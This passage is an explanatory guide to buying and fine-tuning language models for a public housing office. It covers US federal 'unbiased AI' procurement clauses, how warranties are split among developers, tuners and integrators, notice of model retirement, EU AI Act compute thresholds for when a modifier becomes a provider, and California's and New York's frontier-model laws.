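In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", namely truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The following month, FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* quoted a GSA official as saying that the administration wanted the models it bought to put truth and accuracy above "ideological agendas". The administration's AI action plan went further and called for systems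 "built from the ground up" with free expression in mind, which sounds like a requirement about training. The underlying concern is reasonable whatever one thinks of the politics, because if a model's answers lean in one direction, an agency could repeat that lean across thousands of decisions without noticing.

The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025. It described compliance as "material to contract eligibility and payment", according to *GSA's New AI Clause* (Mondaq, 2026). A company that bills the government while breaking a material requirement may face triple damages under the False Claims Act.

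GSA published a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026, three days after the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. The draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also said the system must not refuse to produce an answer because of a vendor's discretionary policies. A vendor that owns the necessary rights can grant the licence by signing, but removing a refusal that comes from the model's training requires finding a prompt that overcomes it or changing the weights.

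The draft also made contractors responsible for their AI suppliers. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-employee firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its model through an API under standard click-through terms. The firm would have had to certify that the model's developer met every requirement, although it had no power to negotiate with the developer.

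GSA's revision of 17 June removed a ban on foreign AI components but tightened the requirement for unbiased AI, dropping the words "commercial efforts" and requiring contractors to ensure compliance. Contractors objected that they couldn't guarantee how another company had trained its model. An integrator usually can't see a closed model's training data or change its post-training. FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

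### What GSA finally required

GSA issued a much milder clause on 28 September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its standing purchasing regulations immediately. The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October. It is not yet a final rule, although Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls it one. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come, so the wording could change again.

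The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. It no longer requires contractors to ensure that a model is unbiased. Instead, they must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to put accuracy and objectivity first, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause also requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which is almost exactly what the housing office wants from its own model.

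"Design, train, and configure" covers work that is often split among different companies. For the document analysis firm, a reasonable effort might mean choosing a suitable model, instructing it to acknowledge uncertainty and testing whether it does. The clause mainly concerns how the model behaves, so these steps may be enough. If GSA had required training for objectivity from the start, the firm's only option would have been to look for another model.

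The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that contractors remain responsible even when they don't control the underlying model. They have seven days to report a material change that makes answers more biased, weakens safeguards or reduces performance. A contractor using another company's model may learn of such a change only if the developer mentions it or the contractor's own tests detect it. The government can also run its own tests and suspend use of the model at any time.

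One of those tests could check for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised as unclear. The criticism is fair, because reviewers may disagree about which answers are ideological. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is easier to test.

A few of the terms concern how the developer made the model. Contractors must look into and disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Prompting the model cannot change whether this happened. The clause is also more lenient on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish their data and code, than for models with only their weights published. This makes sense because outsiders can examine how a fully open model was made.

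### Whether large buyers can influence post-training

Breunig argues that the debate about Anthropic's terms of use missed the larger issue of the judgement that developers build into their models. People use models to inform decisions, and nobody can test every situation in which a model's judgement might matter. Breunig therefore expects the biggest buyers, especially militaries, to insist on auditing and influencing post-training. Breunig supports Anthropic's two limits rather than the Pentagon's position, and thought the talks had probably failed over permitted uses.

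The prediction is plausible because post-training is the cheapest stage for a developer to make a different version of a model for one customer. Claude Gov is the best evidence that it has partly come true. National-security agencies needed a model that would work with classified documents, and Anthropic trained one, so the agencies didn't have to change the model's disposition themselves.

It is less clear whether these agencies directly influenced the training. Anthropic says it designed Claude Gov for their needs, which could mean anything from listening to complaints about refusals to agreeing on training examples. The court records describe the Pentagon testing the finished models, which is much less than auditing post-training. The GSA clause lets agencies request documents about a model's compliance with the unbiased AI principles, but those documents needn't reveal the training data.

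The law may also limit how far a government can pressure a developer over a model's training. The free-speech organisation FIRE (2026) argued in the California case that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. If courts accept that argument, the government could still refuse to buy a model whose training it disliked, but punishing the developer for that training would be harder.

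Anthropic refused to change two sentences in a contract, even though the Pentagon could offer up to $200 million and threaten to exclude the company from its supply chain. The housing office has no comparable leverage, so its best chance of getting specially trained behaviour from a closed developer is probably to ask for something many other customers also want.

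## Who can promise what in the contract

A housing office that can't get a developer to train a model its way can still get accurate promises about the model it buys. A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true of a product, with a remedy if it isn't. It is worth little when the company that signs it can neither check the fact nor change it. For example, an integrator that uses a closed model through an API has to guess whether the developer trained it only on licensed data. If the integrator warrants this anyway, the office might win compensation for a wrong guess, but the warranty isn't evidence of how the model was trained.

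### Matching each promise to a company

Only the developer knows what happened in pretraining and post-training, so a warranty about training history has to come from the developer. An integrator can pass on the developer's signed statement, as long as the contract attributes it to the developer. Whoever tunes the model is responsible for the effects of the tuning, the integrator for the prompts, retrieval and filters it set up, and the office for its own rules and case files.

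In hosted fine-tuning, the customer chooses the examples and the developer runs the training. The developer can promise to train the agreed base version on the uploaded examples with the agreed settings, but it can't reasonably promise that those examples will teach the model to admit doubt.

| Property | Who warrants it | Evidence to ask for | Remedy if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training history, such as licensed data only or images from the start | Developer | Signed statement about a named checkpoint; public training summary; auditor's report if available | Right to leave, refund and moving costs |
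| Capability of the released model, such as reading scans | Developer | Technical documentation; results on the office's own test | A model that passes, or the right to leave |
| Disposition added by tuning | Whoever chose the examples and ran the training | Training examples, settings, and test results before and after | Retraining at the tuner's expense, or return to the earlier checkpoint |
| Behaviour from prompts, retrieval or filters | Integrator | Prompt text, filter settings, log of changes, test of the whole product | Correction by a deadline, then the right to leave |
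| Durability under later training | Whoever runs the later training | Results of a retest after each round | Return to the earlier checkpoint |
| Accuracy of the office's rules and files | The office | Dated copies of the rules; checks on a sample of files | The office corrects them and pays for the retest |

If a warranty about training history turns out to be false, nobody can repair the model, so the remedy has to be money and the right to end the contract. A tuner or integrator can often fix a bad behaviour, so it makes sense to give them a deadline to do so before those remedies apply.

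Nobody can sensibly promise that a disposition will survive all future training, since only a few contrary examples undid the trading charter. A tuner could promise that the disposition will survive a specific procedure, such as further training on 50,000 of the office's case files, and state what score on the office's test counts as passing.

The contract's wording needs as much care as the choice of company. The buyer could replace "trained on our principles" with a statement that the tuner used an attached document to write or score the training examples for a named checkpoint. An office that needs images included from the first step of pretraining has to put that in the contract, because "natively multimodal" can also describe a model like Kimi K2.5, whose pretraining began without images.

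EU law entitles companies that build on a model to some of this evidence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must give them documentation on the model's architecture, its kinds of input and output, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. An integrator that sells in the EU should at least have this document, even if it says it knows nothing about the training data. Developers of free, open-source models may be exempt, unless the model is legally classified as having systemic risk, a category that covers the most advanced models. The documentation may still be too general to show whether a particular book was in the data.

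### Fixed versions, notice and retesting

The value of a warranty about a model's behaviour depends on how precisely the contract describes the version it covers. The contract should name a fixed version, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, because a name ending in "latest" doesn't identify specific weights. It should also fix the system prompt, filters and settings, because an integrator can change these without changing the model.

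OpenAI gave six months' notice before retiring GPT-5, exactly what it promises for generally available models. In 2025 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.5, a preview model, though it may give as little as two weeks for previews. But OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner when safety or compliance concerns require it, so an office that can't stop answering tenants needs a second model it has already tested.

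These periods cover only retirement, so the office should separately ask for notice before the supplier replaces the model, retrains it or changes the filters. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the June draft of GSA's procurement clause gave each role in the supply chain its own duties and required at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes.

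The notice must be long enough for a retest. At five minutes an answer, scoring 3,000 answers takes one full-time person nearly seven weeks. Finishing in two weeks takes more than three people, not counting the time to investigate failures. The contract should let the office run the new version alongside the old one during this time, and leave without a penalty if the new one fails. It should also explicitly permit tests that try to make the model break its rules, since a supplier might otherwise treat them as misuse.

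### Tuned weights after the base model retires

A contract may say that the office "owns" its tuned model, but the value of that ownership depends on which files the office can take away. LoRA's added matrices are useless without the original weights, which the developer of a closed model won't hand over. Nova Forge customers also own models they can't run outside Amazon.

The most portable assets are the training examples, scoring rules, settings, test cases and past results. Another supplier could use them to repeat the tuning on a different model, but the office would have to test the newly tuned model from scratch. An office that tunes an open-weight model should also keep the original weights, the tokenizer and the software it used.

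OpenAI shuts down a tuned model along with its base model, but says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity afterwards and directs them to its sales team. An office that might want this should agree a price and a minimum period before it depends on the model, because it will have little bargaining power once the shutdown notice arrives. It could also ask the supplier to repeat the tuning on the successor and refund the cost if the new version fails the test. Only a supplier that still offers tuning can agree to that, and OpenAI will soon stop offering it.

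Retirement can also destroy evidence about who caused a fault, because the original model may no longer be available to test. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), suggest running the same test on the original and modified models. They would hold the company that modified the model responsible if only the modified version fails, and the original developer responsible if both fail in the same way. If the tuning made an existing fault worse, both companies could be liable. Suppose the original states an unsupported figure in 5 of 500 cases and the tuned version does so in 40. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the tuning probably caused most of the failures.

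Once the supplier shuts down the original model, nobody outside the company can repeat this comparison, so the office should store the original's answers when it accepts the tuned version. Stored answers won't help with kinds of failure the test didn't cover. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit unmodified models for such comparisons. A buyer of an open-weight model already has its own unmodified copy.

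### When tuning makes the buyer a provider in EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties concerning general-purpose models fall on the model's "provider", usually its developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The modification has to change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly, and the main sign of this is:

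compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

Suppose the office tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens, ten times what its case files contain:

6 × 100 billion × 1 billion = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

If the original training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one third of that is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The office would have to train on roughly 280 trillion tokens to use that much compute.

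Developers of closed models often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier can't find or estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

| What the office knows about the original model | Threshold | Threshold divided by the office's 6 × 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| It took 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | About 280,000 |
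| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 5,600 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 56 |

The office is far below all three. For the largest models, though, the fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule, by a factor of 50 in this example. A company that plans heavy training therefore has good reason to ask the developer for the real figure.

Cursor may already have exceeded the threshold. If only a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base, which is about nine times the threshold. The Commission says few modifications may meet its criterion now, but it expects the number to grow.

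A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and new training data. Its copyright policy and public data summary only have to cover the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

With hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear who modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case, and it says control over the weights may be an important factor. That suggests the developer could count as the modifier when it keeps the tuned weights on its own computers.

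The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that they also leave open whether several rounds of tuning count together. Orrick advises modifiers to keep track of every round. For the office, this means recording the parameters and tokens for each job.

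A company may become a provider without training anything. Hacker and Holweg argue that it should count as one if it puts its own name on someone else's model. They think an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid the problem. Orrick also sees a possible exception for modified models sold under the customer's own name, while the Commission's FAQ mentions only the compute threshold. Until someone settles this, the office can easily avoid the risk by not naming the model after the city.

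An organisation can also become the provider of an AI system, as distinct from the model inside it, by using a general-purpose system for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job applicants. An office that wants to use a model to help decide who gets housing should check the high-risk list first, even if it doesn't plan to tune the model.

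### California and New York

California's frontier model law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train such a model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power. On the most natural reading, the housing office isn't a frontier developer, because it has used only 6 × 10^20 operations of its own.

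The case is harder when a company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model that another company trained with 9 × 10^25. The total is over the limit, but neither company exceeded it alone. The wording is unclear about whether the second company should count the first one's training run.

The law gives buyers some useful documents. A frontier developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version. The report must list intended uses and kinds of output, but it needn't include when the model first learned from images. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial, and must explain how they decide in their published safety frameworks. The ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with those frameworks. It usually wouldn't cover a false claim about constitutional training, so the buyer would need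 a warranty for that.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for what happens downstream. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models derived from the original and required developers to take steps against misuse.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk says the Act uses the same threshold as California's and also counts later training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the version the governor first signed, in December 2025. Under that text, a developer that reports an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company may describe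 the limits of its own knowledge. Such a developer will want its customers to tell it what they changed.

### What a compute threshold misses

Compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. A thousand examples were enough to make Mistral far less harmful, and a similarly small dataset could make a model much more dangerous while staying far below the compute threshold. Hacker and Holweg make the same objection, citing emergent misalignment. Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines say who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. By implication, it is the original developer, who may not know that the tuning took place.

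Compute thresholds still have advantages. A company can use the size of the model and the amount of data to work out in advance whether it will cross one, and the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. The EU's threshold also applies equally to models of different sizes because it is relative. A larger model takes more compute to train on the same data, but its threshold is usually higher too. A rule based on behaviour would require every small buyer to run thousands of test cases to find out whether the law applied to it.

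Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a short, structured review of who could be harmed and how. A modifier whose review found a major risk would become a provider even if the modification used very little compute. Tuning on well-curated industrial data would generally pass the review, but tuning on heavily biased data would not. An office that trained its model on discriminatory case files would therefore count as a provider, which it does not under the Commission's criterion.

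It would also catch some training meant to make a model safer. Hacker and Holweg generally treat RL with human or AI feedback as a substantial modification unless tests show that the risks haven't grown. An office that used AI feedback to train a model on its constitution would then have to produce that evidence or take on a provider's duties. Two reviewers could also disagree about the same dataset, though they would get nearly the same figure for the compute used to train on it. The review seems worthwhile where a wrong answer can lead to someone losing their home, but harder to justify for a model that only drafts newsletters.

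The company that tunes a model can be liable for harm whether or not it counts as a provider. EU countries have until December 2026 to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model and puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer under the directive, but isn't liable for defects outside the part it changed. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. A tenant who loses money because of a wrong benefit figure would probably have to rely on national negligence law.

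Developers have their own reasons to address these risks in the contract. Orrick advises them to require documentation, audit rights, prompt notice of any tuning, limits on what customers may change, and compensation if a customer's breach leads to a fine. The office should expect such terms from a commercial supplier and negotiate the details, for example so that an audit of its training doesn't give the developer access to tenants' files. The developer of an open-weight model has less freedom to impose these terms, because it can lose the Act's open-source exemption if it restricts modification. But a free download rarely comes with a negotiated warranty, so an office that wants one would have to pay an integrator or tuner to warrant its own part of the work.
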